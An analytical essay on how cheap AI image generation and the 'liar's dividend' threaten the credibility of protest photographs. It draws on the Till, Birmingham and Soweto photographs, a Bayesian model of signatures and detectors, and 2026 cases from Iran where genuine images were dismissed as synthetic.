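# Synthetic imagery and the credibility of documentary photographs of social movements

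## How photographs came to serve as evidence of injustice, and what cheap generation changes

Protest movements have relied for decades on documentary photographs of marches, sit-ins, funerals and police actions to show what happened, often because the people making an accusation had less public standing than the police force or government they accused. Image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, now let almost anyone produce a convincing photograph of an event that never took place. Some viewers will believe these pictures, and others will refuse to believe real photographs because they know that fakes exist. How much this harms the credibility of movement photographs depends a good deal on why people believed them in the first place.

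### Trace and testimony

One reason to believe a photograph is that light from the scene produced it, falling on film or a sensor, so its content depends on what stood in front of the lens, whatever the photographer believed or wished. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, describes how philosophers such as Kendall Walton and Dan Cavedon-Taylor built on this idea. On this view, a photograph is a trace of a scene, more like a footprint than a report. Someone drawing a crowd can add a person who was absent, but a photographer needs that person to be there. A viewer can also learn something from a photograph that the photographer missed, such as the presence of a stranger in the background.

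Photographs also serve as evidence because somebody testifies to who took them, when and where. The image alone doesn't establish these facts. Film can record an officer swinging a club at a man near a bridge, but we know that this is the Edmund Pettus Bridge in Selma, Alabama, on March 7, 1965, from the photographer, the agency that wrote the caption and the people who were there.

American courts have accepted photographs on two grounds for well over a century. In *Deepest Fakes*, a law review article, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) recount how Georgia's Supreme Court in 1882 admitted a photograph of a dead man's cut throat, reasoning that no witness could be more impartial than the sun. A year earlier, New York's highest court had treated photographs like painted portraits, useful to a jury if other testimony showed them to be good likenesses. Lawyers now call a picture a "silent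 witness" when it counts as evidence in its own right because someone has explained how the recording system works, as with a bank's security camera. They call it "pictorial testimony" when a witness confirms that it fairly shows what she saw, and it only illustrates her words. Diamantis and colleagues are uneasy about both approaches, because jurors hardly treat a vivid photograph as a mere illustration, and a recording admitted as a "silent witness" may have been edited.

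People altered photographs long before computers. DJangi (2024), in *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes*, describes a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback at a Civil War camp, which somebody assembled around 1902 from three photographs. Grant's head sits on another officer's body. Nobody suspected this until 2007, when Kathryn Blackwell, a reading-room assistant at the Library of Congress, was refiling the print and thought something looked off. The library's curator of photography, Micah Messenheimer, told DJangi that knowing a photograph's history helps to establish that it is authentic. Archivists call the documented history of a picture's origin and what happened to it later its provenance.

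Habgood-Coote takes this further and argues that trusting the trace always meant trusting people. A camera, like a thermometer, is reliable only if the people who design and maintain it do their work properly. Readers could rely on news photographs because newsrooms treated manipulation as misconduct and punished it. If that is right, image generators have made it easier to violate the rules of an old practice, rather than breaking a natural bond between pictures and the world. But many protest pictures now come from bystanders' phones and anonymous accounts, and the argument fits these less well than it fits the work of a wire agency with a reputation to lose. There may be no employer to punish manipulation and no editor to contact.

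### What photographs did for three movements

In August 1955 two white men, J.W. Milam and Roy Bryant, kidnapped and murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy from Chicago who was visiting relatives in Mississippi. His mother, Mamie Till Bradley, chose an open-casket funeral so that people would see what the killers had done. David Jackson photographed the body, and *Jet*, a magazine with a Black readership, printed the picture on September 15. In interviews used in the Library of Congress' *The Murder of Emmett Till*, the journalist Simeon Booker recalled that *Jet* had to reprint an issue for the first time, and Cleveland Sellers recalled taking the magazine to school at age 11, as other pupils did. The SNCC Digital Gateway, a history site about the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, quotes an activist who could name ten SNCC workers for whom the picture was the key memory of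 their youth.

Historians dispute the common claim that the photograph also forced white America to face the violence of segregation. Roberts (2015), in *Giving Up the Ghost of National Myth and Dangerous Fictions*, calls this national mythology, noting that few white newspapers reprinted the image, that their coverage was thin compared with the Black press's, and that the Justice Department did not reopen the case until 2004. Gorn (2018), in *Emmett Till's Death Could Easily Have Been Forgotten*, finds that no mainstream newspaper or magazine published the funeral pictures for three decades. Most white Americans first saw them in 1987, in the television documentary *Eyes on the Prize*. The photograph does seem to have influenced young Black activists, though the evidence is mostly recollections gathered long afterwards from people who did become activists. Oral history collections are less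 likely to include people whom the picture left unmoved or frightened into silence.

The photograph's limits also showed in court. According to a *Life* magazine caption from that October, reproduced by WashU Libraries, the all-white jury accepted the argument that the body was not Till's and acquitted within an hour. The defence did not need to claim that the picture was faked. A photograph of a disfigured face does not establish whose face it is; someone has to identify it, and the jury has to be willing to believe that person.

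One photograph of the movement that white readers did see came from Birmingham, Alabama. On May 3, 1963, Bill Hudson of the Associated Press photographed a police officer gripping 15-year-old Walter Gadsden while a police dog lunged at the boy's stomach. Hudson stood a few feet away with a wide-angle lens, according to the High Museum of Art's *Road to Freedom*, and the next morning both the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran the picture on the front page. President Kennedy said it made him sick. VICE News notes that Birmingham's own papers kept it off their front pages, then writes "From that point, history unfolded" and lists the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. That is the usual story, but the order of events is weak proof that the photograph led to the laws. The photograph was real, but it still misled people. Many viewers will have taken Gadsden for a marcher,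 when he was a bystander, as Reading the Pictures (2013) points out.

In *Seeing through Race* (2011), the art historian Martin Berger argues that white editors picked a handful of images out of hundreds of thousands, repeatedly choosing scenes of violent whites and of Black people who suffered with dignity and threatened nobody. These pictures won sympathy and advanced reform a little, but Berger thinks they also limited it, because they let white readers imagine themselves granting rights to people who could take nothing from them. Black newspapers used much the same wire services but told a different story. After the police attack in Selma in 1965, for example, the *Chicago Daily Defender* ran a picture of marchers and troopers lying in a heap together.

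Berger criticizes how photographs were selected, but he states that most of the famous ones were neither staged nor doctored. Selma's sheriff, Jim Clark, made a cruder version of this complaint in 1965, when he accused photographers and reporters of "slanting the news and the pictures" to sell more copies. Even his complaint did not dispute that the photographs showed something real. Officials and mobs who wanted no evidence attacked the equipment. Berger describes how troopers and vigilantes in nearby Marion smashed the street lights and wrecked or disabled reporters' cameras before they beat the marchers. A trooper fatally shot the activist Jimmie Lee Jackson that night.

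Sam Nzima foresaw the same danger in Soweto, the Black township outside Johannesburg, on June 16, 1976. Police had opened fire on schoolchildren protesting against compulsory teaching in Afrikaans. Nzima, a photographer for *The World* newspaper, took six frames of a teenager, Mbuyisa Makhubo, carrying the dying 12-year-old Hector Pieterson, whose sister Antoinette ran beside them. Smillie's *Hector Pieterson and the 16 June photograph that changed everything* (2021) recounts that Nzima hid the film in his sock in case police took his camera. The newsroom argued over whether to print the picture. TimesLIVE's *Voices of June 16* (2016) quotes one side in its headline, "If we use this picture it's going to spark civil war". *The World* put the picture on its front page, and newspapers abroad soon printed it too. Nzima received death threats from the police, fled to his home town and gave up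 photojournalism.

The police killed at least 176 people in the uprising, according to *Fire in Soweto* (Bongwe, 2026). *Seeing Soweto 1976*, by the research project Whites Writing Whiteness, observes that one photograph, the Pieterson picture, has come to stand for the whole uprising while others have faded from view, among them Nzima's own frames of students throwing stones from behind dustbin lids and of a policeman aiming a revolver. But other evidence supported the Pieterson picture, and anyone wishing to deny the scene would have had to deny all of it. The picture had a named photographer and five companion frames, and Pieterson's sister was in it. The reporter Sophie Tema drove the boy to the clinic that declared him dead, and two more photographers, Peter Magubane and Alf Kumalo, were working in Soweto that day.

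### Four kinds of picture that people confuse

A synthetic image is one of several kinds of fake. A generative model produces it, and no camera recorded the scene. In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, officials denied that anything had happened, and share prices dipped briefly at about the same time. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the newest image generators, uses this incident as one of its main examples.

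An AI-enhanced photograph is a real camera picture that software has sharpened, smoothed, coloured or partly redrawn. Suppose a protester films an arrest from across the street and a friend runs a blurred still through a sharpening tool. The software fills in the officer's features and badge number with plausible details, so the sharpened image shows an arrest that happened but may give the officer a face that matches no real person.

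A miscaptioned photograph is a genuine picture with a wrong description. An example would be posting Gene Herrick's Associated Press photograph of a policeman fingerprinting Rosa Parks as a picture of her arrest on the bus. The encyclopedia entry *Rosa Parks Is Fingerprinted by Police* dates the photograph to 1956, but Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery on December 1, 1955. By March 1956 she was on trial in a separate case, alongside E. D. Nixon and 91 others, under a 1921 law against boycotts, according to a wire caption in Chapman University's *UPI* collection.

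Parks also appears in a well-known staged photograph, looking out of a bus window with a stern white man in the seat behind her. The catalogue entry in the Civil Rights Digital Library, *Rosa Parks and journalist Nicholas Chriss*, describes it as staged to mark the end of segregation on the buses in December 1956. The man was Chriss, a United Press International reporter whom *Look* magazine had asked to take part, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Rosa Parks's Symbolic Bus Ride, 1956*. In a passage that History News Network reprints, Chriss later complained that publications ran the picture every anniversary without explaining that he was no "sullen white segregationist".

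Close examination of the image file can help with the Pentagon picture and perhaps with the sharpened picture of the arrest. It will not help with the two photographs of Parks, because they are unaltered and the relevant information is in a caption or catalogue record. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of finding signs of AI sharpening in the arrest picture and concluding that the arrest never happened.

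### Image generation in 2026

Wu and colleagues reviewed the generators available by October 1, 2026, relying mainly on what the makers have published about their models' abilities. They report that current models can produce realistic images, render legible lettering, change one part of a picture through conversation while leaving the rest alone, and in some cases search the web for reference material, so a generated picture can show an invented incident in front of a real street sign. Several companies also release models that users can download and run on their own machines, outside any hosted service's filters.

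Generating an image now costs very little. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* says the company's fastest model produces a picture roughly a thousand pixels across in four seconds for $0.034. The price table in The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images* lists Google's most capable image model at $0.134. At the lower price, a forger can make a thousand attempts at one scene for $34 and keep the best. Whoever built the Grant composite had to find three suitable photographs and join them by hand. Volume has grown too. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products. Presumably almost none of these are meant to deceive, and Wu and colleagues stress that public reporting cannot show how often people misuse the current models.

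Kling AI's November press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Kling AI Launches Kling Image 4.0* (2026), advertises 8K output and, in the company's own description, images that look like photographs straight from the camera. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a test by the image company Everypixel in which 13 production professionals ranked OpenAI's GPT Image 2 above photographs overall, although a direct comparison between the two showed no statistically clear advantage. The panel was tiny and judged images for production work, so its rankings are weak evidence about news pictures. Still, such a result would have been surprising a few years ago.

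For movement photographs, the most troubling ability of image generators may be producing a consistent set. Kling's model makes up to ten matching images from one prompt. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts fourteen reference images and can keep five characters recognisable across images. The Soweto record is strong partly because several frames are consistent with one another. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement among images made from common references is weak corroboration. Six matching frames used to be decent evidence that someone had stood in the street with a camera. Now corroboration requires a photographer who can be found and questioned, or a second source with no connection to the first.

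### Two ways to be wrong

Wu and colleagues call the mistake of believing a fake image false acceptance and the mistake of dismissing a real one false rejection. People who believed the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon made the mistake of false acceptance. Diamantis and colleagues describe an example of false rejection from the 2024 presidential campaign, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were fake. Scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for what a speaker can gain by calling true evidence fake when everyone knows that convincing fakes exist.

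A public that learns to doubt every striking picture will accept fewer fakes but also reject more real photographs, unless it has a better way to tell them apart than general suspicion. False acceptance has received most of the attention, but what follows is mainly about false rejection, because it does the most harm to people like Till's mother or the Soweto schoolchildren, who had a true picture and needed strangers to believe it. In 1976 a policeman who wanted to get rid of Nzima's photograph had to find the film, whereas an official today can claim that a computer made the picture.

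## Why true pictures can lose credibility when fakes are cheap

### The liar's dividend

In 2018 a photograph of Emma González circulated online in two versions. González had survived the mass shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and had become a prominent voice of the student movement for gun control. The original shows her ripping up a large paper target. Someone altered it to show her ripping up the United States Constitution. *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law review article by Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron that coined the term "liar's dividend", opens with this story.

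The damage stayed limited because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation, journalists were following the gun debate closely, and the fakes were poor. Many people still believed the fakes. A bystander who photographs an arrest at night can count on much less help, since there may be no earlier copy to compare the picture with and no reporter on the story.

Most of the article concerns fakes that people believe, but Chesney and Citron treat the liar's dividend as a different kind of harm because "some of the most dangerous lies take the form of denials." Someone facing genuine video of his misconduct might produce a fake that contradicts it, but others may expose the forgery. He can instead call the genuine video a fake. This gets easier as the public learns more about deepfakes, so successful public education increases the liar's dividend.

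One weakness in this prediction is that people may discount a denial from someone who obviously benefits from it. Chesney and Citron expect bias to help the liar, because a denial gives viewers who already want to believe him a respectable excuse to do so. If so, denial works best on people who needed little persuading, which may be enough for a police chief with loyal supporters. Experiments can test how far denials sway anyone else.

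True pictures can also go unpublished even when nobody lies about them. Chesney and Citron worry that news organisations will hold back real, disturbing footage for fear that it will turn out to be fake. An editor who does this may be acting responsibly, but it affects the person who took the footage much as if an official had denounced it as fake.

### Why the doubt can be reasonable

It can be reasonable for a viewer to doubt an authentic photograph. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's notion of information, in which, roughly, a signal carries information by changing how probable something is. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trust video partly because it has been slower and more expensive to fake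 than a sketch, a spoken claim "or even a photo."

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a viewer hears that police beat a kneeling demonstrator and thinks there is a 10% chance that it happened. If it did, there is a 50% chance that a photograph of it will surface. If it didn't, there is a 0.5% chance that a false one will surface, because forgery takes effort. On seeing a photograph, she should be about 92% sure that the beating took place. If image generators make forgery easier and raise the chance of a false picture to 5%, the same photograph should leave her only about 53% sure. A true photograph can therefore lose credibility through no fault of the photographer, because other people can make false ones more easily.

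Some philosophers think that even rare fakes do serious harm. In the *fake barns* case, a standard example in the theory of knowledge, a traveller looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing barn fronts, and her belief that it is a barn is true only by luck. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies this idea to recordings, arguing that nearly all our beliefs from online video might be true and yet "unsafe", because we could easily have been watching a sophisticated fake instead. That may be right about knowledge in the strict sense. But an editor deciding whether to print a picture of an arrest needs it to be very probably authentic, and a handful of fakes among millions of pictures hardly changes that probability.

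Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, is more concerned with how fakes affect what people say. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from what other people say, and Rini argues that recordings help keep those people honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a falsehood directly. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. More often, Rini thinks, people are careful about what they say because someone may have filmed the event. An officer writing a report on a demonstration knows that many people there had phones. If he can dismiss any footage as fake, he has less reason to be accurate, even about the moments that nobody filmed.

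Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for this reason, and uses "backstop crisis" for a public dispute in which someone plausibly dismisses an important recording as a deepfake. Something close to this happened in Gabon in late 2018. President Ali Bongo, who had not been seen in public since a stroke, appeared in a video that opponents said was machine-generated. Rini thinks the video was probably genuine, but says the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

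Rini thinks Photoshop may already have reduced still photographs to something like testimony, as believable as whoever supplies them, and that video has helped sustain trust in them. When a strange photograph of Joe Biden at a campaign rally spread in 2019, for example, a journalist looked for the video to find out what had happened. If Rini is right, people can doubt both a photograph of a protest and the video that would have confirmed it.

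Rini calls her own claims about the consequences "speculative and somewhat vague", and her suggestion that people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony "within a few years" now looks too hasty. But she adds to Fallis's account a reason to care about pictures that nobody has disputed yet.

### The credibility of an unsigned picture

Defences against fakes can affect the credibility of a true picture that lacks one of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) presents a small model of this effect for political recordings in elections, and the same reasoning applies to photographs of protests. The model estimates how likely a picture is to be authentic if it has no signature (a cryptographic record of where it came from) but has passed a detector (software that estimates whether a picture is synthetic).

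Let p be the share of circulating pictures that are synthetic, and c the share of authentic pictures that carry a signature. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a synthetic picture, and f its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags an authentic one. For a picture taken at random, the chance that it is authentic, unsigned and passes the detector is (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f). If forgers can't produce a valid signature, the chance that it is synthetic and passes is p(1 − s). The viewer's picture must belong to one of these two groups, so Bayes' rule gives:

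credibility = (1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − c)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)]

This is the formula Darapaneni and colleagues published, except that they write π for p. For a detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic recordings, the formula gives a credibility of 97% when one recording in ten is synthetic and 88% when three in ten are, matching the values they report.

The table uses a better detector, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

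| Synthetic share (p) | No authentic pictures signed (c = 0) | Half signed (c = 0.5) | Nine in ten signed (c = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Without signatures, a picture that passes this detector is authentic nine times out of ten, even when half of all pictures in circulation are synthetic. The right side of the table shows that signatures, which are meant to protect authentic pictures, lower the estimated probability that some of them are authentic to below 50%.

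Suppose there are 2,000 pictures, half authentic and half synthetic. If nobody signs their pictures, the detector passes 950 authentic pictures and 100 fakes, so 950 of the 1,050 that pass are authentic. If the photographers of 900 authentic pictures sign them, only 100 authentic pictures remain unsigned, and the detector passes 95 of those. It still passes the same 100 fakes, so an unsigned picture that passes is now slightly more likely to be fake than authentic. The photographers who couldn't sign lose credibility, even though their pictures are as truthful as before.

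Passing the detector multiplies the odds that a picture is authentic by 9.5, which is 0.95 divided by 0.1. When nine in ten authentic pictures have a signature, lacking one divides those odds by ten, which cancels the gain from passing.

Darapaneni and colleagues call this "a price on not signing" and regard it as how signatures are supposed to work. Most viewers gain more than they lose, because nine hundred authentic pictures become very hard to deny and the fakes no longer blend in with them. They suggest that eventually "the only unsigned recordings are the ones nobody vouches for." That may suit an election campaign, which can buy the right equipment and wants its name on its material, but not a demonstrator with an old phone, or one who would gladly vouch for her picture if the police weren't looking for whoever took it. It also doesn't help with photographs from 1963, because nobody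 can now sign them at the moment of capture.

### What the formula leaves out

Viewers don't know p, so their calculation depends on their estimate of it. Chesney and Citron's dividend therefore depends on how common people think fakes are, which can be very different from how common they actually are. Publicity about fakes can lower the credibility of pictures even if the number of fakes doesn't rise. For example, if a tenth of protest pictures are synthetic but alarming news stories persuade viewers that half are, those viewers will give an unsigned picture a credibility of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.99.

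A viewer also has to decide whose signing habits to judge a picture by. If wire agencies sign nearly everything and bystanders sign nearly nothing, a missing signature counts heavily against a picture supposedly from an agency but hardly at all against one from a bystander. A viewer who understood this would put the bystander's picture back at about 0.90 even with p = 0.5. The harm in the right-hand column comes largely from judging everyone by the agencies' standard, and an official who wants to discredit a picture has reason to encourage that mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues note that people can also strip signatures out of pictures, and a viewer can't tell a stripped picture from one that was never signed.

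The detector's figures are even less certain. Darapaneni and colleagues expect its sensitivity to fall as generators improve, and they point out that false alarms tend to involve dim, compressed, re-encoded footage, which is what a phone at a rally produces. The formula covers only pictures that the detector passes. If the detector flagged an authentic picture, a viewer who relied on it would give that picture a credibility of about 0.05 at p = 0.5 with no signatures. A forger can also make hundreds of versions of a scene for a few dollars, test them, and post only those that the detector misses. If every forger did this, the sensitivity would in effect be zero, and credibility at p = 0.5 would fall to 0.49 with no signatures at all, as low as when nine photographers in ten sign.

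Most seriously, this calculation leaves out other evidence that viewers consider, such as who took the picture and whether anybody else saw the same thing. Suppose a named photographer and a second, unconnected witness together multiply the odds that a picture is authentic by twenty. The probability then rises from 0.49 to about 0.95. The number twenty is invented, but this kind of evidence does make a picture more credible, which is why the Soweto photograph would be hard to discredit today.

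Political loyalty can have as large an effect in the other direction. Suppose a movement's supporter thinks a tenth of its pictures are synthetic and an opponent thinks nine-tenths are. With no signatures and the same good detector, the supporter should put the probability that a picture is genuine at 0.99 and the opponent at 0.51. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence but different starting beliefs. Rini expects public disputes over recordings to divide people by party for much the same reason. Real viewers probably reason less consistently than this. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that voters mostly don't update their beliefs as the model requires, and suggest that the main harm is giving people permission to disbelieve genuine recordings.

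The formula also divides pictures into only two kinds, authentic and synthetic, and high credibility means only that a camera probably recorded the scene. An authentic photograph with a false caption can pass the detector, carry a valid signature and still mislead viewers. An AI-enhanced photograph of a real arrest fits neither category.

### Older fakes and older alarms

In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs that seemed to show spirits, a New York newspaper asked "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored picture of a UFO on its cover and declared that digital retouching was the end of photography as evidence of anything. Habgood-Coote collects these examples to show how old the present alarm is. Similarly, the historian Abe Gibson writes in an essay for the American Historical Association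 (2021) that the printing press and photography both raised fears for historical evidence, and that these fears proved wrong. He adds that historians may not believe their own reassurances.

Faked pictures of political movements are nearly as old as photography. After the French army crushed the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, in 1871, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold a series of pictures called *Les Crimes de la Commune*. They showed executions by firing squad and the imprisonment of priests, with dates and lists of names. Appert had photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of real Communards and retouched the joins. Habgood-Coote says it is unclear how many buyers were fooled, but in the 1930s a historian still took the pictures for real photographs of staged events.

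Ordinary press pictures were not much more faithful. In 1884 Stephen Horgan wrote that newspapers altered all the photographs they printed to some degree, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'". According to Habgood-Coote, who draws on the historian Andie Tucher, things improved because journalists and news photographers built a professional identity around recording facts and turned "faker" from a neutral word into an insult, and cameras had little to do with the change.

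Denial has a long history too, as the acquittal of Emmett Till's killers shows. But a suspicious public doesn't have to accept every denial. In 2018, a reporter released a recording of Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese official, harassing her. Fukuda said he couldn't identify the voice because he only ever heard his own from inside his body. Hardly anyone believed him, and he soon resigned.

Habgood-Coote uses this history to argue against Rini. If trust in recordings always rested on a shared practice, deepfakes make recordings less reliable but don't change what kind of evidence they are. Anyone who thinks deepfakes make recordings worthless would have to explain why the fakes of the 1890s didn't. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony needs a single backstop, since people can check several accounts against one another.

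The case of the Cottingley fairies supports the view that inspecting an image was never enough. Rini recounts that Arthur Conan Doyle sent the negatives of two girls' fairy photographs to Kodak before vouching for the pictures in 1920. The technicians found no signs of faking but rightly refused to certify the pictures as authentic. Sixty years later, the women admitted that they had posed cardboard drawings.

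Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. In 2023, the philosopher stressed that convincing deepfakes needed large sets of images, skill and considerable computing power, and cited crude videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from the year before. A convincing still picture, at least, now takes a typed description and a few cents. The reassurance that accompanied Habgood-Coote's argument about social practices depended partly on fakes being poor, though the argument itself does not.

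Appert's fakes also cost more and took longer to make than deepfakes do. He needed actors, street views, the faces of his victims and a lot of retouching, and his pictures went on sale after the Commune had fallen. Rini answers people who see nothing new in deepfakes partly by pointing to speed. In 2016 a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm, and the campaign answered that none of the many cameras present had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody could have faked two matching videos overnight. Once people can do that, further evidence becomes a less decisive answer to a denial.

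Rini also argues that a government can bury a true picture of a crackdown by releasing dozens of contradictory versions, until people give up trying to work out which is real. The tactic doesn't require anyone to believe a particular fake. Rini compares this giving up to learned helplessness and notes that authoritarians had already used the tactic with written falsehoods. In 2020 she allowed that mass production might soon undermine photographs as well. The technology now exists, but that doesn't show that governments have used it this way or that the tactic works.

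The sceptics and their critics disagree less than they seem to. Cheap image generation raises p, and forgers who test their output lower s. But the formula omits evidence about an image's source, which editors, archives and named photographers supply. The Tech Policy Press essay *In Post Authenticity AI Age Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* calls technical measures vital but futile unless institutions are renewed. Photography did recover from a period of widespread faking, which partly supports the sceptics. But that recovery depended on a profession that could shame its members, and anonymous accounts do not belong to one.

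Rini also argues that even if people should never have trusted recordings so much, learning to trust them less would cause harm along the way. Nobody alive has practice in settling public disputes without recordings, and the nineteenth-century habits people might fall back on were far less fair to some witnesses than to others. Rini notes that reliable video has sometimes let marginalised people confront a public that didn't believe them, as with phone footage of police brutality against Black Americans. If the public trusts their recordings no more than their word, they will again have to depend on how much strangers believe them.

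## Photographs of protest and repression that were wrongly called fake

People who take real photographs of repression already face accusations that the images are computer-generated. In the cases that fact-checkers and human rights workers have documented, these doubts arose in several ways, and a check that refutes one accusation can be useless against another. Some of the cases come from wars, where people have used the same methods to discredit photographs of the dead and displaced.

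### A fake morgue picture and a real one

In late December 2025, strikes in Tehran's Grand Bazaar over the collapse of Iran's currency grew into protests across the country. On January 8 the government cut nearly all internet connections, and limited access began to return only on January 23, as Almasi recounts in *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026). Security forces killed thousands of people in the crackdown. Hundreds of bodies were taken to the forensic centre at Kahrizak, south of Tehran, where relatives searched among black bags laid on the ground.

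France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) describes how supporters of the Iranian government used a synthetic image to cast doubt on an authentic photograph from Kahrizak. The synthetic image showed hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue and had spread widely before it turned out to be fake. Pro-government accounts then said that AI had also generated the authentic photograph, which shows a young woman mourning in the morgue's courtyard.

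The broadcaster's Observers team responded by working out where the woman had stood. It had already verified several videos from the morgue, two of which showed the same brown-and-beige wall as her photograph. A satellite image from the company Vantor showed that wall and a white building visible in the background of the photograph. From these matches, the team placed her in front of the entrance to a large building with a red roof. Other videos and photographs, taken from different angles, showed many bodies on the ground in the same courtyard.

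So much other evidence came out of Kahrizak by different routes that forgery is far-fetched here, although generators now accept reference pictures and a forger with the leaked videos could have put an invented mourner in front of the right wall. The first video appeared on January 10, and the news agency AFP verified it and its location was identified within a day, according to Euronews' *Video of bodies outside Tehran morgue raises alarm about Iran crackdown* (2026). Vahid Online, an anonymous activist who publishes footage from Iranians, then received twelve more, with a note saying that someone who had recently left the country had carried them out. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* compared the building in the videos with an architectural rendering of the centre, and noted a screen that showed families photographs of the dead, numbered out of 250 and dated January 9.

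Three more videos arrived on January 14. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) matched the brickwork, a blue sheet, a truck and a bare tree to earlier footage, and recognised a man at the truck by the trim on his jacket. A forger would have had to keep these details consistent across clips that arrived days apart from several people. The report did not vouch for the sound, which included crying and singing.

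Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, also reported from the centre on January 11. Its reporter mainly blamed "rioters" for the deaths but conceded that most of the dead were "normal people". Anyone who called the mourner's photograph fake was therefore disputing a scene that state television had shown. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking project, used documents visible in IRIB's report to estimate how many bodies had arrived on January 8 and 9. Factnameh had earlier estimated from public videos that the morgue could hold at most about 800 bodies.

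The synthetic picture showed hundreds of bodies, which was close to the facts. Such a fake gives viewers some reason to be careful with the next picture from the same place, since someone is evidently inventing them, but no reason to think the morgue was empty.

The same thing happened with pictures of the streets. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist with a large following, posted a picture that supposedly showed the bloody aftermath of the January killings. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, identified it as AI-made within hours, and Yakoby deleted it. In *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*, Full Fact also judged the picture very likely AI-made, citing nonsensical shop signs, but said that the killings had happened. Users had shared the picture thousands of times.

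Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that defends video and photographic evidence of human rights abuses, and Afsaneh Rigot, founder of the digital rights group The De|Center, think the picture did harm even after it was deleted. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), they argue that it gave the Iranian government a discredited fake with which to dismiss all documentation of January, though they don't cite an official who used it this way. The evidence is firmer for another fake, a synthetic video shared by the opposition broadcaster Iran International. It showed political prisoners supposedly on their way to a Revolutionary Guard base to serve as human shields. According to Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, Iran's judiciary formally exposed the video as a fabrication, then used it to dismiss prison documentation in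 general as enemy psychological warfare. The broadcaster quietly took the video down.

### Retouched portraits of eight women

On April 21, 2026, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Islamabad, President Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release the women. The post included a screenshot of Yakoby's claim that Iran was preparing to hang all eight. The White House repeated the message on X, and the State Department published a Persian translation on Instagram.

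*Trump Truth Social Post Does NOT Show '8 AI-Generated Women' Facing Execution* (Payne, 2026) describes portraits in a Trump post that had black backgrounds, a halo of light and very smooth skin. By the next day, an X account was mocking Trump for begging Iran to spare "8 AI-generated women". Payne asked Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group in Oslo, which said that the women were real and that one of them had been sentenced to death.

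Alimardani reports that a revolutionary court in Tehran had sentenced Bita Hemmati to death in mid-April, along with her husband and two neighbours. Mahboubeh Shabani, 33, faced a capital charge for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle and was still awaiting a verdict. Security forces had taken two others, both teenagers, from their homes. Panah Movahedi, a kickboxer, had disappeared during the protests on January 9, and her family had heard nothing since. As far as anyone outside knew, Ensieh Nejati had been under arrest since January 10. Golnaz Naraghi, an emergency physician, and Venus Hossein-Nejad, a member of the Baha'i religious minority, were out on bail.

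Iran's judiciary called Trump's post "fake news" on the day it appeared, saying that some of the women were free and that the others faced prison at most. The first claim was true, but the second is hard to reconcile with Hemmati's sentence or Shabani's charge. The accusation about AI came from strangers online. The judiciary didn't have to say anything about the photographs, because Trump had attached a false claim (eight imminent executions) to real prisoners, and refuting that claim was enough to cast doubt on the prisoners too.

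Trump announced the next day that Iran had agreed to free four of the women at once and give the other four a month in prison. Alimardani found no human rights group, court filing or reporter as a source for these numbers. Within hours, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted its own grid of eight women in headscarves, labelled as AI-generated, with a caption that asked for Trump's help and thanked ChatGPT. The joke depended on viewers seeing no difference between a retouched portrait of a real prisoner and a generated image of a woman who does not exist.

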